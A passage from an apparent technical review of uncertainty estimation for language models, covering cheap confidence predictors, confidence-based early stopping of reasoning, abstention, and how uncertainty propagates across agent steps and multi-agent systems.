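Because the network predicts a whole density, it can also score a particular answer. Its scores separated the model's answer to a question from answers to other questions with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62. The network could therefore catch an answer attached to the wrong question, but not most factual errors.

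Future confidence distillation starts from marked answers. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the answer to predict whether it was correct. A second predictor sees only activations from the question and learns to match the first probe's estimates:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the estimate made after answer *i*, and *ĉ*ᵢ is the prediction made from the question. Only the predictor that produces *ĉ*ᵢ runs when users ask questions. It outperformed a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers, probably because an estimate of 0.6 gives more information about a borderline question than a single success or failure does.

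The next table shows how much accuracy each low-compute predictor loses. The first four rows are averages over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the last three are averages over five models with up to 32 billion. MMLU is a test of academic knowledge, used here without answer options.

| Cheap predictor | Questions | Costly estimate | AUROC, costly | AUROC, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
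| Semantic entropy probe | Trivia | Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.759 |
| Semantic entropy probe | MMLU | Semantic entropy | 0.663 | 0.628 |
| Semantic self-distillation | Trivia | Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.708 |
| Semantic self-distillation | MMLU | Semantic entropy | 0.663 | 0.623 |
| Future confidence distillation | Facts | Probe after the answer | 0.756 | 0.731 |
| Future confidence distillation | Logic | Probe after the answer | 0.722 | 0.696 |
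| Future confidence distillation | Mathematics | Probe after the answer | 0.668 | 0.652 |

Phillips and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on marked answers. It scored 0.771 on trivia and 0.679 on MMLU, better than both methods that learned from the spread of answers. On MMLU it also did better than semantic entropy. A developer who has marked answers from the right subject may therefore gain nothing from these two methods. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on correctness, which would be a reason to prefer them when users' questions are hard to predict.

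On trivia, semantic self-distillation had an AUROC of 0.708, against 0.699 for the spread of the 32 answers it learned from, but the sampled estimate was weakened in this comparison because the researchers reduced each answer's meaning to 16 numbers to make the distribution easier to learn. With 128 numbers, the sampled estimate reached 0.757, while the small network stayed near 0.70. Results also varied between models. For Qwen3-4B, the network's predictions barely followed the real spread of answers in some configurations, so Phillips and colleagues recommend checking this on held-out questions before using the method.

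The baseline for future confidence distillation is a probe trained directly on the question, which had AUROCs of 0.696 on facts, 0.628 on logic and 0.634 on mathematics. By these averages, distillation closed 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap between that probe and the one used after the answer. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because those figures average the models' separate results. On factual questions, distillation lowered ECE from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the probe used after the answer.

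Kale also reports that 25 training examples are enough for the distilled predictor to beat a direct probe trained on the same number. This understates the data needed, because the first probe had already learned from the full training set of about a thousand marked answers. The predictor worked on new datasets of the same kind but gave inconsistent results when moved between facts, logic and mathematics. Kale did not test it on long reasoning traces. In tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, such traces made a linear probe on the question less accurate.

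The training reduces total computing only if the system handles enough questions. Semantic self-distillation used 128,000 sampled answers. A system that would otherwise sample ten answers per question now generates nine fewer, so it makes up for the training samples after about 14,000 questions. For a reasoning model with 8,000-token traces, the training answers alone would total about a billion tokens. Phillips and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning already produces many answers to each training question, so a company that trains its own models could reuse those.

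### Using a costly estimator selectively

A system can also keep the costly estimator and run it only when a cheap one gives a reason to. If the cheap estimate costs *c*₁, the costly one costs *c*₂, and the system runs the second on a fraction *f* of questions, the average cost per question is

$$c_1 + f c_2$$

Hossain and colleagues consider their method too slow to run on every input, so they recommend running it on only some. Running it on one batch in ten would raise the average time per batch from 62.9 to about 206 milliseconds, which is 3.3 times the original time, compared with 22.7 times if it ran on every batch.

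The same approach works for sampling. Suppose a reasoning model writes one trace with a stated confidence, and the system requests nine more traces only for the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence. The average is then 2.8 traces per question instead of ten. With the times in the worked example, most users wait 80 seconds and the rest wait 200, because the nine extra traces start only after the first has finished. If the system requests just one extra trace for those questions, the average falls to 1.2. The results of Del and colleagues for two samples would support this choice.

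Extra samples may also help least when the model is usually right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in most settings, combining the confidence stated in several responses worked better than using a single stated confidence. But when accuracy was high, a few inconsistent responses could pull the combined confidence too low and worsen calibration.

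Such a system can catch only the errors that its quick first estimate flags. If a wrong answer comes with high stated confidence, as most did in the tests of Wang and colleagues, the slower check never runs. A probe may be a better first filter because it can detect some repeated errors, which sampling would miss.

Another option is to draw samples one at a time and stop once the majority is clear. Sakai and colleagues list several such stopping rules, some based on simple heuristics and one with a statistical guarantee. These rules save computing but lose the time saved by writing traces in parallel. Three 80-second traces in sequence take 240 seconds, twice as long as the ten parallel traces in the worked example. Stopping partway through a trace can save both time and computing.

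### Evidence from production systems

Published measurements from systems in everyday use are scarce. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at the bank Capital One, where customer-support staff ask questions about internal procedures. The system retrieves relevant documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then reads the question, the documents and the answer in one pass, and a small network turns its activations into a confidence estimate. If the estimate is too low, the system withholds the answer.

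Huang and colleagues rejected repeated sampling because it takes too much time and computing for staff who need answers in real time. In their tests, the system displayed 70.1% of its answers, and 95% of those were correct. Activations from the 16th of the model's 32 layers worked about as well as those from the last, so the confidence pass can stop halfway, which roughly halves its computing and shortens the wait. These results support the cost model's prediction that an extra reading is practical where extra answers are not, but the system they tested used retrieved documents and had no long reasoning traces.

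Timings from research code may not apply to a production server. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the same 13-billion-parameter model with a standard research library and with vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests at once. The research library handled 2.8 requests per second, and vLLM handled 14.1. Parallel samples take less computing time on a server like this, but a method that needs access to activations may not run on it without changes.

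A stated confidence can add more time than its ten tokens take to write, because developers often force the model to use a fixed format so that software can find the number. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a recent version of vLLM and found that enforcing a format reduced the tokens written per second by about 5% to 21%, while older estimates had suggested a reduction of half or more. If the format applied to the whole response, this slowdown would far outweigh the ten tokens, which add only 0.1% to an 8,000-token trace. A developer can avoid most of the slowdown by letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only for the final answer and its confidence.

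No published study appears to have compared all these estimators on one production server under a realistic load, so the waiting times in the first table are estimates from a simple model. A developer would need to measure the actual times on the intended hardware with the usual number of simultaneous users.

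## Using confidence to stop reasoning early

A confidence estimate can save time if a system computes it while the model is still reasoning. Under the previous section's assumptions, an 8,000-token trace takes 80 seconds to write, so stopping it after 5,000 tokens would save 30 seconds. A system running a single trace can stop once the model is confident in its current answer, and one running many traces in parallel can drop those in which confidence has fallen.

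### Stopping once an answer is ready

Reasoning models often continue long after they have reached their final answer. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting short the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and making it answer. After 20% of the reasoning steps, the model correctly answered 60.8% of the competition problems in MATH-500 that it had solved with full reasoning. On the science questions in GPQA, the figure was 35.1%. The best stopping point varied from question to question, so a fixed limit would stop some traces too early and others too late.

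Their method, DEER, looks for a stopping point as the model writes:

1. Let the model reason until it writes "Wait", which often signals that it is about to check its work or change its approach.
2. Replace that word with a prompt for the final answer, and let the model write a trial answer.
3. Average the highest token probability at each of the trial answer's *n* positions:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\,p_i(a)$$

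4. If *C* exceeds 0.95, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model write its response. Otherwise, discard the trial answer and continue from "Wait".

DEER uses token probability to decide when to stop reasoning, although that probability was a poor guide to correctness in the factual tests described earlier. A high *C* shows that the model has settled on an answer, which is a good reason to stop whether or not the answer is right.

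Across four distilled models, DEER shortened responses by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. In the conference version, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) report reductions in length of 19.1% to 80.1% for 11 models, again with slightly higher accuracy. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.9 saved few extra tokens and lowered accuracy a lot, while thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results.

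The Qwen3 models were overconfident in their trial answers. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), DEER therefore requires these models to write the end-of-reasoning marker themselves after the trial answer, as well as meet the confidence threshold. On MATH-500, requiring only the marker gave higher accuracy than using only the confidence threshold.

The gains in accuracy probably come partly from traces that would otherwise never have produced an answer. In one example, the model found the right answer in its first step and then checked it in an endless loop, which DEER stopped in time for the model to answer. A fairer comparison would also make the model answer when an ordinary trace reaches the token limit.

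### Following confidence through the trace

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* and found that DEER lowered average accuracy for all four models they tested. They also noted that DEER can't stop a trace if the model's confidence never gets high enough. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B wrote about 12,000 tokens when it was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong, so much of the computing went into failed attempts.

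Their own method, CoDE-Stop, collects trial answers as DEER does but has two reasons to stop. The first is high confidence, with a threshold that starts at 0.9 and soon rises to 0.95. The second is a long record of unstable confidence. If *c*ᵢ is the confidence of the *i*-th trial answer, that step counts as unstable when

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

The left side is the confidence the next trial answer would have if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5, which counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.8, which doesn't. At step *k*, the method adds up the unstable steps:

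$$D_k = \sum_{i \le k,\ \text{unstable}} \left(1 + \ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right)$$

Here *T*ᵢ is the number of tokens written by step *i*. When the trace reaches token 10,000, an unstable step at token 1,000 counts 3.3 times as much as one that has just occurred. Early steps get more weight because confidence tends to rise late in a trace even when the answer is wrong. The system stops when *D*ₖ reaches a limit, which the researchers chose using a small set of other problems and scaled to the usual number of steps in each test.

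The table gives averages over MATH-500, GPQA, the GSM8K school problems, and the problems from two AIME mathematics competitions. The token counts include trial answers.

| Model | Correct, no stopping | DEER | CoDE-Stop | Tokens, no stopping | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 8,344 | 6,294 | 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 7,532 | 4,684 | 4,287 |
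| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 64.2% | 63.3% | 7,514 | 6,292 | 5,848 |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% | 72.0% | 71.3% | 5,729 | 4,830 | 4,622 |

Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop reduces token use by 25% to 50%. That range matches the reduction in reasoning tokens alone, with every test weighted equally. Based on the totals in the table, CoDE-Stop used 19% to 43% fewer tokens. It used 4% to 8% fewer tokens than DEER, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more, so its advantage at these settings is modest. The largest drop in accuracy was on GPQA, where Qwen3-14B went from 65.2% to 54.2%.

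A simpler rule, adding a limit of 40 reasoning steps to DEER, also reduced the tokens used on wrong answers, though CoDE-Stop reduced them further at the same accuracy. Trace length alone is therefore a useful warning sign of a wrong answer, but using confidence as well saved more tokens in this test.

### What trial answers cost

In mathematics, a trial answer is usually only a few tokens long, so it takes little compute. CoDE-Stop's trial answers added about 2% to the reasoning tokens of three models and 7% to those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That model wrote "Wait" far more often, with about 99 steps per AIME trace compared with 14 to 16 for the others. Yang and colleagues measured 43% to 47% lower latency on two mathematics tests, even though their software paused the reasoning for every trial answer.

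Frequent or elaborate trial answers can use more tokens than they save. A method called Think-or-Not explores several possible answers at the end of every sentence. It shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 8,344 tokens to 6,595, but the trial answers brought the total to 11,668.

Another drawback of stopping reasoning early is that the model sometimes keeps reasoning anyway. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model wrote a second end-of-reasoning marker after DEER had inserted the first. QwQ-32B did so in 34% of its responses and Qwen3-14B in about 1%. When the distilled 14-billion-parameter model was tested on MATH-500, it never wrote a second marker after ending its reasoning itself, and it wrote one more often as DEER cut more of the trace.

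Some of the continued reasoning was useful. Koh and colleagues increased the same model's attention to the inserted marker, which shortened the affected MATH-500 responses from 1,678 tokens to 777. Accuracy on those responses fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, but a gain on the other problems offset this loss.

### Training a model to stop sooner

A developer can also train a classifier to decide when to stop. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict whether the answer at a given point would match the answer after full reasoning. Its inputs include how probable the current answer is, how fast that probability is changing and how often the leading answer has switched. The full method also trains the reasoning model to propose stopping points, which the classifier accepts or rejects. On four sets of medical and mathematical questions, average reasoning length fell from 4,799 tokens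 to 1,290, and accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%.

Because the classifier's target is the model's own final answer, it should stop as readily on a wrong answer that will not change as on a right one. This saves tokens without reducing accuracy, but a decision to stop is not evidence that the answer is right.

Training a model to predict its confidence can shorten its reasoning even without a stopping rule. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) let models reason about AIME problems and collected trial answers just before each "Wait". They then trained each model to complete a sentence about its confidence so far with the trial answer's token probability as a percentage. Only the percentage counted in training, which did not reward short reasoning or use correct answers.

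Afterwards, the models answered questions in the ordinary way, with no request for confidence. Averaged over five tests in mathematics, science and programming, they wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens:

| Model | Change in tokens | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | −11.1% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −10.3% | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | −19.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
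| GPT-OSS-20B | −11.1% | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers shuffled the confidence figures between examples for two of the models to check whether the figures mattered. With shuffled figures, Gemma's output was no shorter than before training, and Nemotron's was 4% longer. Replacing the confidence figures with marks for right and wrong trial answers also worked less well.

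It is still unclear why this training shortens reasoning. The model may learn to detect when more reasoning is unlikely to help. Before training, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, although reasoning after that point rarely improved the answer. The training doesn't teach calibration, because its targets are token probabilities, not rates of success.

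In the same tests, DEER lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 44.2% to 17.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 89.7% to 47.1% on HumanEval, both tests of programming. Yang and colleagues had already noted the likely cause. When confidence is averaged, a program's many predictable tokens hide doubt about the few that matter, a problem that also affects long traces. With a stricter threshold of 0.97, however, their own 14-billion-parameter model had gained 4.3 points on HumanEval. DEER's results therefore depend heavily on the model and settings, and a developer should test it on the intended task.

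### Dropping weak traces from a vote

When a system samples many traces and takes a majority vote, as in self-consistency, it can save tokens by abandoning some of them. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method for this called DeepConf. It measures confidence at each token from the *k* most probable candidates:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

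*C*ᵢ can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. It is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities, and the negative logarithm of a very small probability is large. With two candidates, *C*ᵢ is 0.69 if their probabilities are 0.5 each and 2.31 if they are 0.99 and 0.01.

A single uncertain token means little, so DeepConf averages over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. For each question, it proceeds as follows:

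1. Write 16 complete warm-up traces. The confidence of a trace is the lowest average in any of its windows.
2. Set a threshold *s* that the most confident 10% of these traces would pass (the strict setting) or the most confident 90% (the lenient one).
3. Start further traces, and stop any trace as soon as its current window average falls below *s*. A stopped trace has no vote.
4. Weight each remaining trace's vote by its confidence *C*ₜ, so that the total for answer *a* is

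$$V(a) = \sum_{t} C_t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(t) = a]$$

5. Finish when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or after 512 traces.

In the strict setting, the threshold depends on only one or two warm-up traces, since 10% of 16 is 1.6.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the strict setting with GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 complete traces. The total fell from 323 million to 49 million, about as many as 78 complete traces per problem, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Some of this saving comes from ending the vote early in step 5, whereas the ordinary vote always used all 512 traces. GPT-OSS-120B solved 91.8% of these problems with a single trace, so on many of them a clear majority would have formed quickly without any confidence measure.

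The better-known increase from 97.0% to 99.9% comes from a different use of the method, which saves no tokens. The model finished all 512 traces, and the vote counted only answers from the 10% with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens. On 30 problems, a gain of 2.9 points is less than one problem. The same filter produced a more convincing gain on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, where it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9%.

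Strict filtering can also remove correct answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, it lowered accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%. On BRUMO 2025, a competition at Brown University, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 82.9% when the filter used each trace's least confident windows, but rose to 89.4% when it used the last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident errors. If wrong traces are among the most confident, keeping only the top 10% can turn a wrong minority answer into the majority answer. On the four mathematics competitions, the lenient setting saved 19% to 59% of the tokens and never lowered accuracy by more than a point.

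### Whether the score measures confidence or length

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so a score that merely tracked length would also predict errors. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether this explains DeepConf's results. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 8,000 in all. Mallappa then compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, leaving out those that reached the token limit. The table shows how well each score ranked them:

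| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Trace length alone did better on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the confidence score from the logarithm of trace length and kept only the part of the score that the line did not explain. That part ranked traces no better than chance.

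The lowest window average depends on a trace's length because it is a minimum, so it can fall as the trace grows but can't rise. Confidence drifts slowly over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a 2,048-token average doesn't remove these drifts. Each further stretch of text is therefore another chance for a new low, even if the reasoning is no worse. If confidence only varied independently from token to token, length would hardly matter, because averaging 2,048 values would shrink that variation by a factor of about 45.

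Mallappa checked this within individual traces, where the lowest average fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K between tokens 2,048 and 6,144. Shuffling the tokens of each trace, which keeps the values but destroys the slow drift, shrank the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals that had the same mixture of slow and fast changes but were otherwise random, the lowest average fell by 1.10 and 0.75, so the drift alone was enough to produce the effect.

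Sampling fewer traces also worked as well as stopping traces early. With half the compute of 16 full traces, it reached 90.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 88.4% for the best early-stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. These comparisons simulated early stopping on traces that had already finished, and used four warm-up traces instead of DeepConf's 16.

The audit is strong evidence that a confidence score needs to be compared with length, but weaker evidence that DeepConf fails where Fu and colleagues tested it. The model was very small and the problems were fairly easy. Of the traces that produced an answer, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window, so their score was their average confidence. Only 31 of the 200 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, which leaves wide margins of error. The vote on MATH-500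 also had almost no room to improve, because it was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one trace was right on 92.5%.

On harder problems, a large model writes longer traces, and choosing better among them can change many more answers. The 14-point gain on HMMT 2025 shows that the filter can select useful traces. But the main results in *Deep Think with Confidence* don't include a ranking by length, so they can't show how much of that gain simply preferring short traces would have achieved.

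### Stopping in order to abstain

DEER, CoDE-Stop and DeepConf all return an answer in the end, even if confidence has stayed low throughout. A system can instead stop a trace that is unlikely to succeed and abstain, leaving the question to a person or a stronger model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, built such a system with a probe that estimates, after every token, the probability that the final answer will be right:

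$$V_t = \Pr(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{question and first } t \text{ tokens})$$

To train the probe, they let the model finish its solutions and labelled every position in each solution with that solution's final outcome. This avoids judging intermediate answers, which the model might later correct or replace with wrong ones.

The system abstains as soon as *V*ₜ falls below *r*, the value of abstaining on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If it abstains on a fraction α of questions and gets a fraction *S* of the rest right, its average reward is

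$$J = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)S$$

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and the reward for abstaining, *r*, is 0.3. If it abstains on 40% of the questions and answers 75% of the rest correctly, its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.57.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates of *V*ₜ, this rule never earns less than always answering or than deciding from the question alone. The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose *V*ₜ is 0.25 and the next step will reveal whether the approach works. Abstaining now earns 0.3, while taking that step and abstaining only if the approach fails earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 on average. Because the reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens used, the reason to stop partway through is to save computing.

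In practice, the rule did much better than deciding from the question alone or at one fixed early token. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, Phi-3-mini got 16% right without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. At the same abstention rate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. But abstaining this often means fewer right answers overall. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini would give about 6 right answers instead of 16, and Qwen about 9 instead of 43.

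Waiting for evidence reduced the savings moderately. At an abstention rate of 10%, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a probe that decided from the question alone, and at a rate of 90% it saved 92% to 95% as many. The comparison did not include a probe that decided at the end of the solution. Such a probe would save no tokens but would use the most evidence, so without it the loss of accuracy from stopping early is unknown.

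A developer can set the threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate, and then only the ranking of the estimates matters. Setting the threshold from the value of abstaining requires calibrated estimates, and Davidov and colleagues found that calibration could be improved. Their probes transferred well between school and competition mathematics, but both models they tested are older and write much shorter solutions than current reasoning models. In a trace of thousands of tokens, a model has many more chances to recover from a bad start, and the rule would have to avoid stopping the model before it recovers.

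## How uncertainty builds up across steps and between agents

If a task takes 20 steps and each step is 98% reliable, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, provided that errors at different steps are independent. If they are not, the chance can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% when no task contains more than one error, because the 20 failure rates of 2% then add up to 40% of tasks. It is 98% when all the errors fall in the same 2% of tasks.

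The buildup of uncertainty is most serious for agents, language models that carry out a task by planning, calling tools such as a search engine, and acting on the results. It also affects the steps of a reasoning trace and systems in which several agents message each other.

### From single steps to the whole task

Calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the result. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with a two-step task that depends on a hidden coin toss. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each 0.5 is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. For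 two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In agents, an early error often causes later ones. This makes ρ positive, so the simple product is too low. For longer tasks, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to find the right answer. The exact formula for the reliability *R* of a task with *T* steps uses λₜ, the chance that step *t* fails when all the earlier steps have succeeded:

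$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

An ordinary success rate for step *t* differs from 1 − λₜ because it also counts the runs that had already gone wrong.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes the product of the step confidences too high. If an agent states 99% confidence in steps that are 98% reliable, the product over 20 steps is 82% instead of 67%, so an error of one point per step grows to 15 points. Lin and colleagues measured the effects of both overconfidence and correlated errors. When models answered four unrelated questions in a row, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times as much influence as the correlation.

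The correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. The researchers counted a step as an error if it lengthened the remaining route to the goal, as computed by a built-in planner. For the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the actual success rates of the steps gave a prediction that 49% of runs would be error-free after 20 steps, but the true share was 62%. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true share was 27%.

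A confidence estimate at the last step can warn a reader not to trust the result, but it comes too late to prevent earlier actions, such as sending an email. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that a system needs estimates at intermediate steps, while it can still backtrack or try another approach. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. The agents' stated confidence gave little warning of these first errors, averaging 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama on the mistaken action.

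### How a guess becomes a premise

Uncertainty gets lost when an agent writes down a conclusion without its confidence. Suppose an agent finds two founding dates for a company, assigns 1998 a 60% probability, and writes "founded in 1998" in its notes. A later step calculates the company's age from the notes and gets the calculation right 99% of the time. The model may then give the age with 99% confidence, although the age has only about a 59% chance of being right. Sampling the last step ten times would not reveal the problem, because all ten answers would probably agree, giving a semantic entropy of zero.

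*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the transfer of a result from one step to the next a handoff. A handoff can also happen through an agent's long-term memory. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that stores a guess without its confidence can later retrieve it as a fact.

Handoffs between agents can also make a repeated claim look like independent confirmation. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common. If they work independently and all say yes, the odds that yes is correct are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or about 98%. If the second and third agents copied the first, the chance is still 80%. The vote is unanimous in both cases, so a system needs a record of which agents read which messages to weigh it correctly.

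### Combining scores along a path

An early attempt to carry uncertainty forward was SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, which Qiwei Zhao and co-authors introduced in 2024. Its input is an uncertainty score *u*ₜ for each step, such as an entropy. It gives each score a weight *w*ₜ that depends on the situation and adds them up:

$$U = \sum_t w_t u_t$$

Suppose three steps have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, for a plain average of 0.27. If the second step is decisive and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.40. The weights depend on how far the reasoning has drifted from the question and how well it fits what the agent has observed. The result can be used to rank runs by risk, but it is not a probability of failure.

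Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, object that SAUP has to learn its weights from tasks with known outcomes in the same domain, and that it doesn't explain how uncertainty moves from one step to the next. Their own method, published in June 2025, divides the uncertainty of a decision *y*ₜ on task *x* into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t;\, y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)$$

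The first part, intrinsic uncertainty, is the spread of possible decisions at step *t* once all the earlier decisions are fixed. The second part, inherited uncertainty, is how much the current decision depends on each earlier one, measured by mutual information, *I*. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two files and then always edits the one it opened. Once it has opened a file, the edit is certain, so the intrinsic uncertainty of that step is zero. At the start of the task, it could still end up editing either file, so the inherited uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

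Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent might have taken, and the number of paths grows exponentially. UProp samples some of them instead:

1. Draw ten possible decisions for the current step, pick one at random and carry it out.
2. Repeat until the task ends. This gives one complete path, with nine unused alternatives at each step.
3. Produce ten such paths.
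4. Estimate the intrinsic part of each step from the spread of its ten decisions. Estimate the inherited part from how much the chosen decisions at earlier steps differed from their alternatives.
5. Add the parts, adjust for the number of steps and average over the paths.

Step 4 is based on the idea that an earlier step adds little uncertainty if the agent would have done nearly the same thing anyway. Duan and colleagues measured how much decisions differed by comparing the text of each, which is a crude measure for computer commands because changing one character can change what a command does.

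UProp was tested on five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. On Linux operating system tasks, its average AUROC for predicting errors was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven simpler methods, which averaged an ordinary uncertainty score over the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, UProp scored 0.628 against 0.593. The gains were modest, and a simpler method did slightly better in two of the ten combinations of model and task.

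Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total after the first few steps. This second finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formula adds a term for every earlier decision, so the inherited share tends to grow with the number of steps.

UProp's main drawback is the number of decisions it must sample. A five-step task requires ten paths with ten decisions at each step, or 500 in all. Sampling whole paths is also impractical when actions have lasting effects, because an agent can't repeat an action such as deleting a file to measure its uncertainty.

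### Errors passed between agents

UProp treats a task as a single line of decisions, but in a system of several agents, one agent may rely on messages from many others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, published a method for such systems in August 2026. They draw each output as a point in a network, with an arrow to every later output that used it. An output is wrong if the agent makes a fresh mistake or accepts a mistake from an earlier output. The estimated probability that output *v* is wrong is

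$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p)$$

Here *u*ᵥ is the agent's own uncertainty, taken from its stated confidence or token probabilities. For each earlier output *p* that the agent used, *r*ₚ is the probability that *p* is wrong, and αₚᵥ is the probability that the agent accepts *p* when *p* is wrong. In practice, the agent supplies αₚᵥ by rating from 0 to 1 how far it relied on each message. The system can update the estimate after every message without running anything twice.

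In one example, a question states that four painters worked 3/8 of a day every day for three weeks, and asks how many hours each one worked. The answer is 21 × 9, or 189. Two of three specialist agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25. A fourth agent, the summariser, followed them and reported an uncertainty of only 0.10. It had accepted the two wrong answers at 0.9 each and the right one at 0.3. The specialists' own uncertainties were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, so the formula gives

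$$1 - 0.90 \times (1-0.18)(1-0.27)(1-0.015) = 0.469$$

Liu and colleagues tested chains, hierarchies like this one, and networks of equals, each with four agents. The table shows AUROCs for errors in the final answer when all the agents were copies of Qwen3-8B and stated their own confidence. In the "Full acceptance" column, α is always 1.

| Structure | Questions | Last agent's confidence alone | Full acceptance | Reported acceptance |
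|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | School mathematics | 0.505 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| Chain | Medicine | 0.600 | 0.785 | 0.791 |
| Hierarchy | School mathematics | 0.516 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| Hierarchy | Medicine | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Network of equals | School mathematics | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.563 |
| Network of equals | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.854 |

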